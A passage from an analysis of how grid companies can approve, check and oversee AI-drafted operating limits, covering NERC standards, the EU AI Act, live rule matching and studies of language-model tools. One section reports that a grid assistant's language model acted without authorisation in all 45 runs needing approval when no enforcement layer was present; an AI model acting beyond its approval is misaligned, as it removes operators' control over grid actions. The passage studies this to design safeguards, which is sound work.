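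North American grids have a broader provision. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator (meaning the company) to act to keep its area reliable. Generators and local network companies must follow its instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. This gives the control room considerable authority over other companies, but no general permission to ignore limits.

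A departure from an approved rule should have a recorded reason and an end time, and the next shift should start from the approved rule. The log entry also needs to be labeled as a departure so that software that drafts rules doesn't later treat it as normal practice.

Software can also recommend departing from a rule, but the authority to do so should stay with the operator. The software's recommendation has had no independent check, has no shadow record, and arrives when the operator has least time to examine it.

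### Approving a method instead of each limit

None of this works for software that refits the formula for interface K every 15 minutes. People instead have to approve the method that produces the formulas, the range in which the results may take effect, and a fallback.

Grid companies already approve limits without examining each one. An engineer who approves the formula 860 + 0.6G approves a limit for every value of G in the range, but can still check whether 0.6 is sensible. The automatic software changes the 0.6 as well and may replace G with another quantity, so the approver has to judge a procedure for choosing formulas.

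An approval for interface K might contain these parts, with invented figures:

| Part | What the approver signs |
|---|---|
| Method | The software version, the losses to simulate, a one-sided fit and a 20 MW operating margin |
| Check on every formula | An N-1 simulation at the limit the formula gives for the current grid state |
| Permitted range | Limits from 850 to 1,250 MW, rising by no more than 40 MW at each refresh |
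| Fallback | 850 MW, or 650 MW if plant P is off |

The cap on changes should apply only to increases. If a generator fails and the safe limit falls by 150 MW, a cap that also applied to decreases would keep operators above the new limit for most of an hour.

The fallback can also be unsafe if the software calculates a limit below the permitted range, such as 800 MW. A program that then switches to the 850 MW fallback raises the limit just when the calculation indicates a problem. The fallback should therefore never exceed the latest calculated limit. CISA and its partners advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but each company has to work out what is safe to return to.

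People keep some real oversight under this arrangement. They choose which losses to guard against and how much margin to keep. They can stop the software and reconstruct afterwards why it produced a given limit.

Under this arrangement, no person has the chance to notice that a particular limit makes no sense on a given day. If the true limit is 1,050 MW and the software produces 1,200 MW, the result is inside the permitted range and triggers no alarm. The N-1 simulation should catch the error, unless it uses the same faulty grid model as the fitting software.

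Reviewing a sample doesn't restore that protection. If one formula in 50 is wrong and the errors are independent, an engineer who checks three formulas a day and spots every error in them has about a 6% chance of finding a wrong formula on a given day, and about an 84% chance over 30 days. Sampling can reveal within weeks that the method has a fault, but it will almost never stop a bad formula before operators use it.

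Remedial action schemes are the closest precedent in North America. These schemes detect a specified condition, such as the loss of two lines, and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. They act too quickly for anyone to approve each action, so people approve the scheme beforehand. Under NERC's standard PRC-012-2, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, reviews a new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service. Planners must evaluate each scheme at least once every five full calendar years, and the owner must analyse each operation, normally within 120 days.

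A company could treat the fitting software like a remedial action scheme, with a review before service, regular re-evaluation and an analysis after each failure. But a remedial action scheme stays the same between evaluations, while the software would produce about 175,000 formulas for interface K in five years. It would be more sensible to re-evaluate the software every few months and after any change to it.

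Approving the method is a reasonable trade-off for limits on overheating, where operators usually have some minutes to correct an error. It is much harder to justify for limits whose violation could cause cascading outages, at least until the software has a long record of running in shadow mode.

### Whether EU law treats a drafting tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest operating duties on "high-risk" systems. For critical infrastructure, Annex III (reproduced by SpringLex, 2024) covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool that drafts operating rules for a grid is therefore high-risk only if it counts as a safety component.

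*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation or performance optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

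The exception matters because the supplier decides the intended purpose. One supplier could market a drafting tool as protection against blackouts, and another could market the same tool as a way to use more of the grid's capacity. If the tool drafts a limit 150 MW too high, the danger is the same however it was marketed.

The Commission's examples don't settle the question. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then merely enriches the decision. In a control room, the same program could easily do both. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability but sees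 no direct link between the system and the potential harm. An operating limit is more directly linked to potential harm because operators follow it.

The right-hand column below is an inference from these examples, and a regulator could reasonably disagree with the second and third rows.

| Use of the software | Closest official example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting old tickets for engineers | Managing trouble tickets: not high-risk | Not high-risk |
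| Drafting limits that engineers recalculate before release | Anomalies that an operator checks: not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Refreshing limits that nobody reviews individually | Support for decisions on grid stability: high-risk | Probably high-risk |

For the tool in the second row, the main question is whether its failure would endanger anyone despite the company's own checks. The company can argue that an engineer recalculates every limit, and a regulator can reply that people reviewing machine output miss many of its errors. I expect the answer to depend on how strong the independent calculation is, since a signature alone adds little protection.

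Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, wants the narrower reading. In its response to the Commission's consultation, it asked the Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms", arguing that a broad definition adds compliance work without adding safety. Eurelectric has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to do that work, but it has a point about the first row of the table, where heavy documentation would protect nobody.

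According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat a system as high-risk only if the company using it is also a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. The Annex III entry doesn't contain this condition, so it rests on the Commission's interpretation. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the new definition became law.

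The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. They don't apply to a system already in service by then unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore install a drafting tool in November 2027 and have none of these duties for years. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside the tool would count as a significant change. State-owned grid companies will also need advice on whether they are public authorities.

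### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must be able to understand the tool's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

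For software that refreshes limits, the stop button should bring up the fallback instead of leaving the screen without a limit.

Under Article 14, an operator can disregard the system's drafts and refreshed formulas. Once an authorised person has approved a limit, it is the company's own rule, and Article 14 doesn't by itself permit an operator to break it. The company still has to set out a procedure for emergencies.

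Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for grid limits, so a company that wants an independent engineer to check each rule must make that its own requirement.

The company using the system has separate duties under Article 26 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who can comment on a draft but can't block it arguably lacks the necessary authority. The Act lets the company decide how to organise the work.

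*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of labour because the Act's provision on automation bias falls mainly on providers, while the bias also depends on the system's design and the context of use. For example, a supplier can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the company using the tool may still give its reviewer 40 drafts a day. The analysis also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. This is consistent with the experiments in which telling people to verify a machine's directives made no difference.

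Many grid companies may build such tools themselves, and Eurelectric has asked the Commission to confirm whether a company that does so counts as both provider and deployer. If so, it would have to meet both sets of duties.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July, already requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to help their staff understand it, whether or not the tool is high-risk. Companies don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

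### Binding duties in North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and a company that violates them can be fined. FAC-011-4 requires each reliability coordinator to document a methodology for setting operating limits. Under FAC-014-3, transmission operators must follow that methodology when they set their limits, while the reliability coordinator sets the limits that guard against instability and cascading outages.

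These standards don't mention AI, but they restrict what software can contribute. If the methodology requires an engineer to simulate certain losses, a limit that a language model copied from an old ticket would not comply, even if the number were correct. A grid company also can't release a new limit in the most dangerous class on its own authority. Companies and coordinators have the duty to set and keep limits, and they can't excuse a breach by saying that software drafted the limit.

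State regulators can add their own duties. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures. The order's definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, so utilities would probably have to list a rule-drafting tool in the inventory, though the order does not require them to get approval for it.

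### Advice and draft standards

CISA's principles are not legally binding, but they could still matter because New York's regulator plans to evaluate utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The regulator has not committed to using CISA's principles, but a utility might struggle to justify ignoring advice from nine government agencies.

The most useful advice from CISA and its partners is to try a system first on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside live operation, and only then in production. They also want companies to know how often the system raises false alarms or misses real problems, and to log its decisions under an identity separate from any human user's. An investigator could then tell whether an engineer or the software changed the limit on interface K.

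The guidance places language models mostly in business networks, and predictive models closer to the equipment. A rule-drafting tool can run in the business network, since it can work on exported tickets with no connection to the control system. But the rules it drafts still reach the control room, so separating the networks doesn't protect operators from a wrong limit, and whoever approves the rules has to catch it.

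China has a draft standard specifically for this technology, the China Electrotechnical Society's *Power Grid Dispatch Knowledge Graph Construction and Fault Handling Framework* (2023). It is a consultation draft of a group standard, which companies in China adopt voluntarily. Two software companies drafted it, one of them part of State Grid. The draft covers extracting rules from dispatching regulations and fault reports, and calls for machine learning to generate critical interfaces and stability margins.

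Under the draft, companies must name the people responsible for each step in detecting and correcting errors, and experts must confirm updates that software has processed. During a fault, a person must confirm the key judgments and operations. These requirements are sensible and more specific than most of CISA's.

The numerical targets are less convincing. Companies must update the graph at least once a week, and at least 95% of the updated content must be valid. If 200 facts change in a week, a company could get ten wrong and still meet the target. The draft also sets a target of 90% accuracy for the definitions of entities and relations but 98% for the reasoning that depends on them. It doesn't explain how the reasoning could be more accurate than the definitions, unless the two figures measure different things. It also doesn't require anyone to simulate an extracted limit before operators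 use it.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Two older industries have had to show that written procedures are right and that people can follow them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for that work, NUREG-0899 (1982), cover technical accuracy and call for evidence that operators can use the procedures without confusion or delay. A procedure has to match the labels and instruments in the control room, and the smallest permitted crew has to be able to carry it out. Plants test this by talking through the procedure at a table, walking through it in the control room, and running it on a simulator.

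The same tests would expose problems in the interface K rule that would not show up in a power-flow calculation. For example, a crew of two on a night shift might need 12 minutes to find plant P's output on the right screen, apply the formula and call the operators of G2. If the grid can tolerate an overload for only 10 minutes, the rule fails even though its limit is correct. However, the tests take considerable labour. Nuclear plants can do this much work because they have relatively few emergency procedures and rarely rewrite them, whereas drafting software might produce hundreds of rules in a month. A grid company would have to reserve simulator trials for the most important rules.

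US chemical plants follow a less burdensome model. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to sites that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to review their operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with actual practice, and to certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate.

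Besides the annual certificate, the rule requires employers to review any change to equipment, technology or procedures before making it, unless they are replacing like with like. They must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and whether the operating procedures need to change too. On the fictional grid, this requirement would have prompted a review of the interface K limit before plant P closed, and the annual certificate would have been a second chance to catch it.

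A manager can sign such a certificate without reading anything, so a grid company that adopts yearly certification should attach a record of which limits engineers recalculated that year, which version of the grid model they used, and which limits changed. The company should list any limit that engineers did not recalculate as uncertified and due for review.

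## What must be checked when a rule is used

An approved rule is correct only under its stated conditions, which can stop holding within an hour. Control-room software therefore has to check those conditions against the live grid state each time before an operator relies on the rule. If the software selects the wrong rule or uses a wrong measurement, operators may apply a valid limit to a grid state it does not cover.

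Suppose the company has released the narrowed rule for interface K. When line A is out and line B is in, the flow limit is 1,200 MW if plant P's output, G, is 500 to 700 MW, and 860 + 0.6G MW if G is between 300 and 500 MW. One afternoon, line A is out, line B is in, plant P is producing 480 MW, and the flow across the interface is 1,170 MW.

### Matching a rule to the grid

The software checks each condition against live data. The conditions on the two lines hold, but 480 MW is below the required 500 MW. The software therefore withholds the 1,200 MW limit and shows the pre-approved lower one, 860 + 0.6 × 480 = 1,148 MW. The flow is 22 MW above this lower limit. If generator G2 can reduce the flow by 6 MW a minute, the operator needs about four minutes to correct this.

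If the company had approved only the 1,200 MW limit, the operator would have no approved limit for this state. The operator would have to ask the planning engineers for a study and hold the flow at a cautious fallback level until they answered.

The screen should show the reason as well as the number, for example "1,200 MW withheld: plant P at 480 MW, rule needs 500 MW". An operator who sees the limit drop by 52 MW without explanation may assume the software has failed and keep operating at 1,170 MW.

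Grid companies have matched limits to live conditions for decades. Since 1982, the control centre at Hydro-Québec, which runs Quebec's grid, has had limits that change with the state of the grid (Huang, Loud and colleagues, *Experiences and challenges in contingency analysis at Hydro-Quebec*). According to *Generation planning and operation under power stability constraints* (Besner, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2024), the company now has a separate expression for every stability limit and every arrangement of the grid that its engineers have studied. Each expression consists of nested sums, minimums and maximums. One of the smallest depends on three hydroelectric plants, while the expression for power flowing into the south can have more than 4,900 parts, so no operator could choose between such expressions by eye.

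Matching software also has to check assumptions that no longer appear in the rule. Besner and colleagues shorten their expressions before planning software uses them. In their example, part of an expression takes the smaller of 100 and 22,500 − 50P, where P is a plant's output. If P can't exceed 400 MW, the second figure is always at least 2,500, so a program deletes it. If the plant's owner later adds a generator and output rises above 448 MW, the deleted figure would be the smaller one. The shortened expression could then give a wrong limit, and reading it would not reveal why.

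AEMO relies partly on its staff to match constraint equations to the state of the grid. According to AEMO's *Constraint Frequently Asked Questions*, each equation models one limit for one configuration of the grid, such as a named line being out. AEMO groups the equations into sets, lists the required set beside each planned outage, and switches the equations on and off by set. This works well when the outage follows the plan, but if a crew starts two hours early, a program that reads only the schedule will apply the wrong set. Something similar happened in Germany in 2006. The program should also read the positions of the circuit breakers and alert the operator when they don't match the schedule.

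### Missing and wrong measurements

A condition can hold, fail or be unknown. When it is unknown, the software should assume whichever answer leads to the safer limit.

| Condition | Live information | Result | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A is out | Breakers at both ends are open | Holds | Continues checking |
| Line B is in | No signal for eight minutes | Unknown | Treats line B as out and tells the operator to call the planning engineers |
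| Plant P produces at least 500 MW | Meter reads 505 MW, give or take 10 | Unknown | Withholds the 1,200 MW limit |
| Plant P produces at least 300 MW | No reading | Unknown | Withholds both limits and shows a fallback |

Following the third row can leave a small amount of safe capacity unused. If the meter can be wrong by 10 MW, the software should allow the 1,200 MW limit only at readings of 510 MW or more. At a reading of 505 MW, the formula gives 1,163 MW, so the operator loses 37 MW of capacity that may have been safe.

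In the last row, the company can't use the formula without the missing reading. It could instead use the 650 MW fallback it approved for times when plant P is off, since the limit should be at least that high with some of the plant's generators running.

Software that replaces a plant's missing output reading with zero will treat the plant as off, which can mislead operators as badly as keeping the last valid reading. The Greek grid assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built leaves missing measurements blank and reports the state of the grid as incomplete. When a calculation finds no solution, the assistant reports the result as unavailable rather than reporting no violations.

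Wrong readings are harder to catch than missing ones. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a control room that received data through a main and a backup system. A corrupted database in the backup gave wrong states for hundreds of points. The control room then lost its state estimator, the program that combines all the measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. It also lost the program that tests what would happen after a further fault. Operators switched to a simpler backup calculation and asked the regional coordinator to watch for dangerous faults.

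Matching software that read the corrupted data directly would have found a value for every point, so it would not have withheld any rules. It should therefore use the state estimator's results where possible, and withhold any rule whose conditions depend on data that two sources report differently. But this makes it dependent on the estimator. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes another estimator that failed to find a solution for 37 minutes. Operators could still see the measurements and control the grid, but they had no live analysis of further faults.

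How long a control room can manage like this depends on its backups. Staff of the US regulators visited nine control rooms to find out, according to *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper August 2021* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021). T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* reports their conclusion that operators could handle limited losses of data or tools but needed other data sources for losses longer than two hours. A company that adds matching software should include it in the same drills, so that each shift practises finding the right limit by hand.

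### Language models applying rules to live data

A language model could do the matching instead of ordinary code. Liu, Wu and Liu (2025), in *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, tested this with a simple rule that flags any measurement at least three standard deviations from its usual average. They simulated a test grid with 118 connection points, took snapshots of 255 measurements each, and altered three measurements by 15% in some of the snapshots. A small open language model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified each snapshot as normal or abnormal.

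| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, raw measurements only | 36.2% |
| Language model, with averages and standard deviations added | 56.8% |
| Language model, with only the distance from average in standard deviations | 71.8% |
| Ordinary code applying the rule | 88.8% |
| Language model choosing the measurements, separate detector deciding | 94.0% |

The first row isn't a fair test of the model, which couldn't apply the rule without the averages. In the second row, the model had everything it needed but did little better than chance. In the third, other software had already done the arithmetic, so the model only had to look for a number of 3 or more. The published figures imply that it still raised a false alarm on about 56% of normal snapshots, compared with 22% for the code.

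A larger model would probably do better, but the small one took about 47 seconds to answer even in its best form. Ordinary code can compare a number with a threshold almost instantly and get the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues do not propose replacing the code. In their best system, the language model selects the relevant measurements beforehand and takes no part in the live decision. That system raised no false alarms but missed 12% of the altered snapshots. The simple code missed none, so a control room might still prefer it.

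The case for using a language model is stronger when rules are hard to express as thresholds. In *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one to check dispatch operations against written regulations, partly with operating data from Guangdong. It was right 90% of the time on average and took 5.6 to 7.0 seconds per query. Engineers don't have to reprogram it whenever a regulation changes, which is an advantage over fixed code. But a tool that is wrong in one check out of ten is only reliable enough to prompt an operator to look again. A language model could help find the rules that mention interface K, and code should then test whether plant P produces 500 MW.

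### Choosing a procedure after a fault

During a fault, an operator may need to find the right procedure among hundreds of documents within minutes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at State Grid's East China branch, built a system for this (*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model-Based Intelligent Auxiliary Decision-Making for Transmission-Line Fault Handling*, 2026). It retrieves procedures and past cases that fit the fault, and a language model drafts advice from them.

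Searching by wording alone can retrieve a procedure for a different kind of fault. When one phase of a line touches the ground, for example, current flows into the earth, but when two phases touch each other, almost none does. The documents for both may use nearly the same words. Zhou and colleagues therefore score each document on four things and add the scores with these weights:

| Part of the score | Weight | What it compares |
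|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.30 | The wording of the question and the document |
| Electrical features | 0.25 | Voltages and currents now and in past faults |
| Physical consistency | 0.30 | The measurements and the physics of the fault type in the document |
| Metadata | 0.15 | Voltage level, equipment type, rule version and dates |

Using a weighted sum to handle versions is risky, because a document with the wrong version can lose at most 0.15. Suppose a withdrawn procedure matches perfectly on everything except its metadata and scores 0.85. The current version matches perfectly except that its new wording scores only 0.4 for text, so its total is 0.82 and it ranks below the withdrawn procedure. The system checks versions again after this ranking and lowers or removes documents that are too old. For an operating limit, it should always remove a document with the wrong version.

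The system also calculates how confident it can be in its evidence:

confidence = σ(γ₁S − γ₂H − γ₃C)

Here S is the top document's score, H measures how evenly relevance is spread across the documents, C measures how much the documents conflict, and the γ terms are adjustable weights. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If confidence is too low or the conflict too great, the system gives no definite instruction and prompts the operator to review the evidence.

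As written, H barely changes when one document is clearly more relevant than the others. The system turns each score Sᵢ into a weight pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ) and calculates H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. H is 1.10 when three documents are equally relevant and falls only to 1.05 when one scores 0.9 and the others 0.3. Unless γ₂ is very large, the request for human review therefore depends almost entirely on the top score and on detecting conflicts.

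The paper's main example is a real fault on a 500 kV line in the mountains of eastern China in February 2024. The voltage on one phase fell to 10.9 kV while the others stayed near 297 kV, and the air was cold and humid. The system diagnosed ice on the insulators and advised against re-energising the line until crews had found and cleared the fault. The system took 10 to 20 seconds, compared with 5 to 15 minutes for an operator searching through documents.

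Zhou and colleagues then tested several versions on 70 questions about faults. They measured how often each produced statements that lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with physics or the procedures.

| Version | Unsupported | Equivalent number out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.9% | 2 |
| Without physical consistency | 7.1% | 5 |
| Without metadata | 8.6% | 6 |
| Without confidence control | 10.0% | 7 |
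| Text search only | 11.4% | 8 |
| General language model, no documents | 21.4% | 15 |

The results favour the full system over text search, but the test is very small and the two differ by only six questions. If they were equally good and their answers independent, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The Wilson interval for the full system's rate runs from about 1% to 10%. The test cannot isolate the value of version data, because removing the metadata also removed voltage level and equipment type.

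Senior dispatch experts graded the answers by common rules and settled disagreements by discussion and majority opinion. The paper doesn't report how many experts there were, what relationship they had to the developers, or whether they knew which version had produced each answer. If they did know, that could easily have influenced the six-question difference between versions.

### Enforcing the operator's approval

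A request for human review protects the grid only if the software can't act without an answer. The protective layer around Mylonas and colleagues' Greek grid assistant met this condition in all 1,416 runs (118 tasks, repeated on four language models). Without the layer, the main model acted without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval.

The layer issues a permit for each proposed action. Each permit covers one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs. It works only once and expires after five minutes by default. The language model can propose an action but can't issue or use a permit.

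The test shows that the software enforced approval, but not that the approvals were sound, because a test program approved the proposals in place of an operator. In a longer series of runs with the main model, three proposals named one line for a simulated outage when the task required two. The layer correctly held each proposal until the test program approved it. All three still counted as properly authorised, although an attentive operator should have rejected them.

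The restricted actions, a simulation of line outages and two forecasts, were also mild, since none switched real equipment. An operator who approves dozens of harmless simulations a day may get into the habit of approving everything, so a control room should ask for approval only where refusing would matter.

For live rules, the permit should also depend on the state of the grid. Suppose an operator approves a plan at 10:00 to raise the flow across interface K, and line B trips at 10:02. The user, the tool and the inputs haven't changed, so a permit tied only to these would stay valid until 10:05. The software should cancel the permit as soon as any condition of the rule fails.

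A correctly authorised system can still read the wrong data. In 11 of 310 ordinary tasks, the main model chose the wrong source, day, hour or number of records. For example, it retrieved solar output when the task required wind output. Each number was genuine and had a label and a time, so an operator could have noticed the mistake. On interface K, the equivalent would be reading plant P's forecast output of 520 MW instead of its actual output of 480 MW. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether operators catch such errors.

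### What an override reveals

Operators will sometimes override an approved rule, and the reason determines what needs repair.

| What the record shows | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions held, but the limit was unsafe or far too low | Bad rule | Suspend the rule and study the interface again |
| A condition failed, but the software showed the limit anyway | Bad match | Correct the matching software and keep the rule |
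| The meter read 520 MW while plant P produced 480 MW | Bad measurement | Repair the meter and withhold rules that use it |
| The rule and the match were right, but a fire crew needed a line off | Justified departure | Keep the rule and record when the departure ended |

Confusing the first two does lasting harm. If an engineer responds to a bad match by lowering the limit, the company loses capacity during every later outage, and the matching fault remains and can affect other rules.

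AEMO's operating procedure, *Dispatch*, sensibly separates checking whether a limit is needed from checking whether its value is correct. When a limit seems too strict, staff first establish what it is for and whether the grid needs it at that time. They then estimate the correct value from network studies and compare it with the value in use. AEMO starts this review as soon as possible, and within 30 minutes of the problem occurring.

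The company needs a record made at the time to tell these cases apart. The software should save the rule's version, each condition with its measured value, source and time, and the limit shown on the screen. The operator adds the action taken and the reason for it, but can wait until the grid is stable to do so. Without the saved values, nobody can tell a week later whether plant P was producing 480 MW or 520 MW.

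Override counts also need a denominator. Six overrides in ten uses suggest a bad rule, while six in 300 may only reflect unusual days.

Overrides are much better at exposing limits that are too low than limits that are too high, because operators notice when a strict limit blocks cheap power but aren't restricted by a generous one. Reviews of binding limits, meaning those that restricted the flow, have the same weakness. The Economic Regulation Authority reports that such reviews are routine in Western Australia, along with feedback from the control room. It also describes live security monitoring as a backup measure. This monitoring can expose a dangerous limit. If it shows that losing line C would pull voltages too low while the flow is within the rule's limit, the rule is wrong or does not apply.

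### Suspending a rule and its relatives

A bad rule should stop affecting operation before the investigation ends. AEMO can block a faulty equation without removing the others in its set, and can put a simple fixed limit in its place. The block applies to the equation in every set that contains it, so the same fault doesn't return during a different outage. But if engineers correct the equation and keep its name, the block remains, and the grid will run without the corrected limit until someone lifts it. AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) still includes the section on blocking.

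The control room should have more freedom to suspend some kinds of limit than others. AEMO doesn't allow control-room staff to revoke a stability limit that looks too strict, because they lack the tools to work out how much further the flow could safely go. Likewise, for interface K, the shift could lower the limit immediately, but only the planning engineers could raise it.

The company should then look for other rules with the same fault. Suppose the 1,200 MW limit proves unsafe because the study behind it left out the loss of a capacitor bank. Other limits from that study may have the same gap, so an engineer searches the provenance records for every rule that cites the study. AEMO stores the source of each equation and often the date of the advice behind it, which makes such a search possible.

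If the fault came from a misread ticket, the engineer looks for rules that the same version of the drafting software produced from similar tickets; if it came from a renamed line, the engineer looks for every rule that mentions the line. Suspending, for example, 12 rules at once could force large changes in flow across the grid, so it is usually better to recalculate the most dangerous limits the same day and put temporary margins on the rest.

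### Logs that confirm their own rules

Once operators follow a rule, their logs record its effects. Suppose the safe limit during an outage of Line A is 1,250 MW, but the approved rule sets 1,000 MW. The line is out for 120 hours that year, and operators keep the flow at or below 1,000 MW throughout. Software that later reads the logs will find 120 hours of consistent practice, all of it produced by the rule, and draft the same limit again.

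A limit that is too high gains support in the same way, because the further fault that would expose the error is rare. Each year without such a fault adds more supporting entries, even though nobody has tested the rule again.

Systems that learn from past cases are especially likely to treat their own earlier advice as independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues' system retrieves past faults to support its advice. If operators follow that advice and the company files the result as a new case, the system may later retrieve that case to support the same advice. If operators follow a doubtful recommendation ten times, it could appear to have ten independent cases behind it.

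To prevent this, the control-room software should mark each log entry with the rule and version that guided the action. A program that drafts or retests the rule can then ignore the operators' choice of flow in those entries, since that choice shows only that they followed the rule. The program should keep the physical measurements, which are still good evidence. For example, if the study behind the limit predicted 395 kV at a flow of 1,140 MW and the meters read 388 kV, the difference is evidence against the study, even though operators chose that flow because of the rule.
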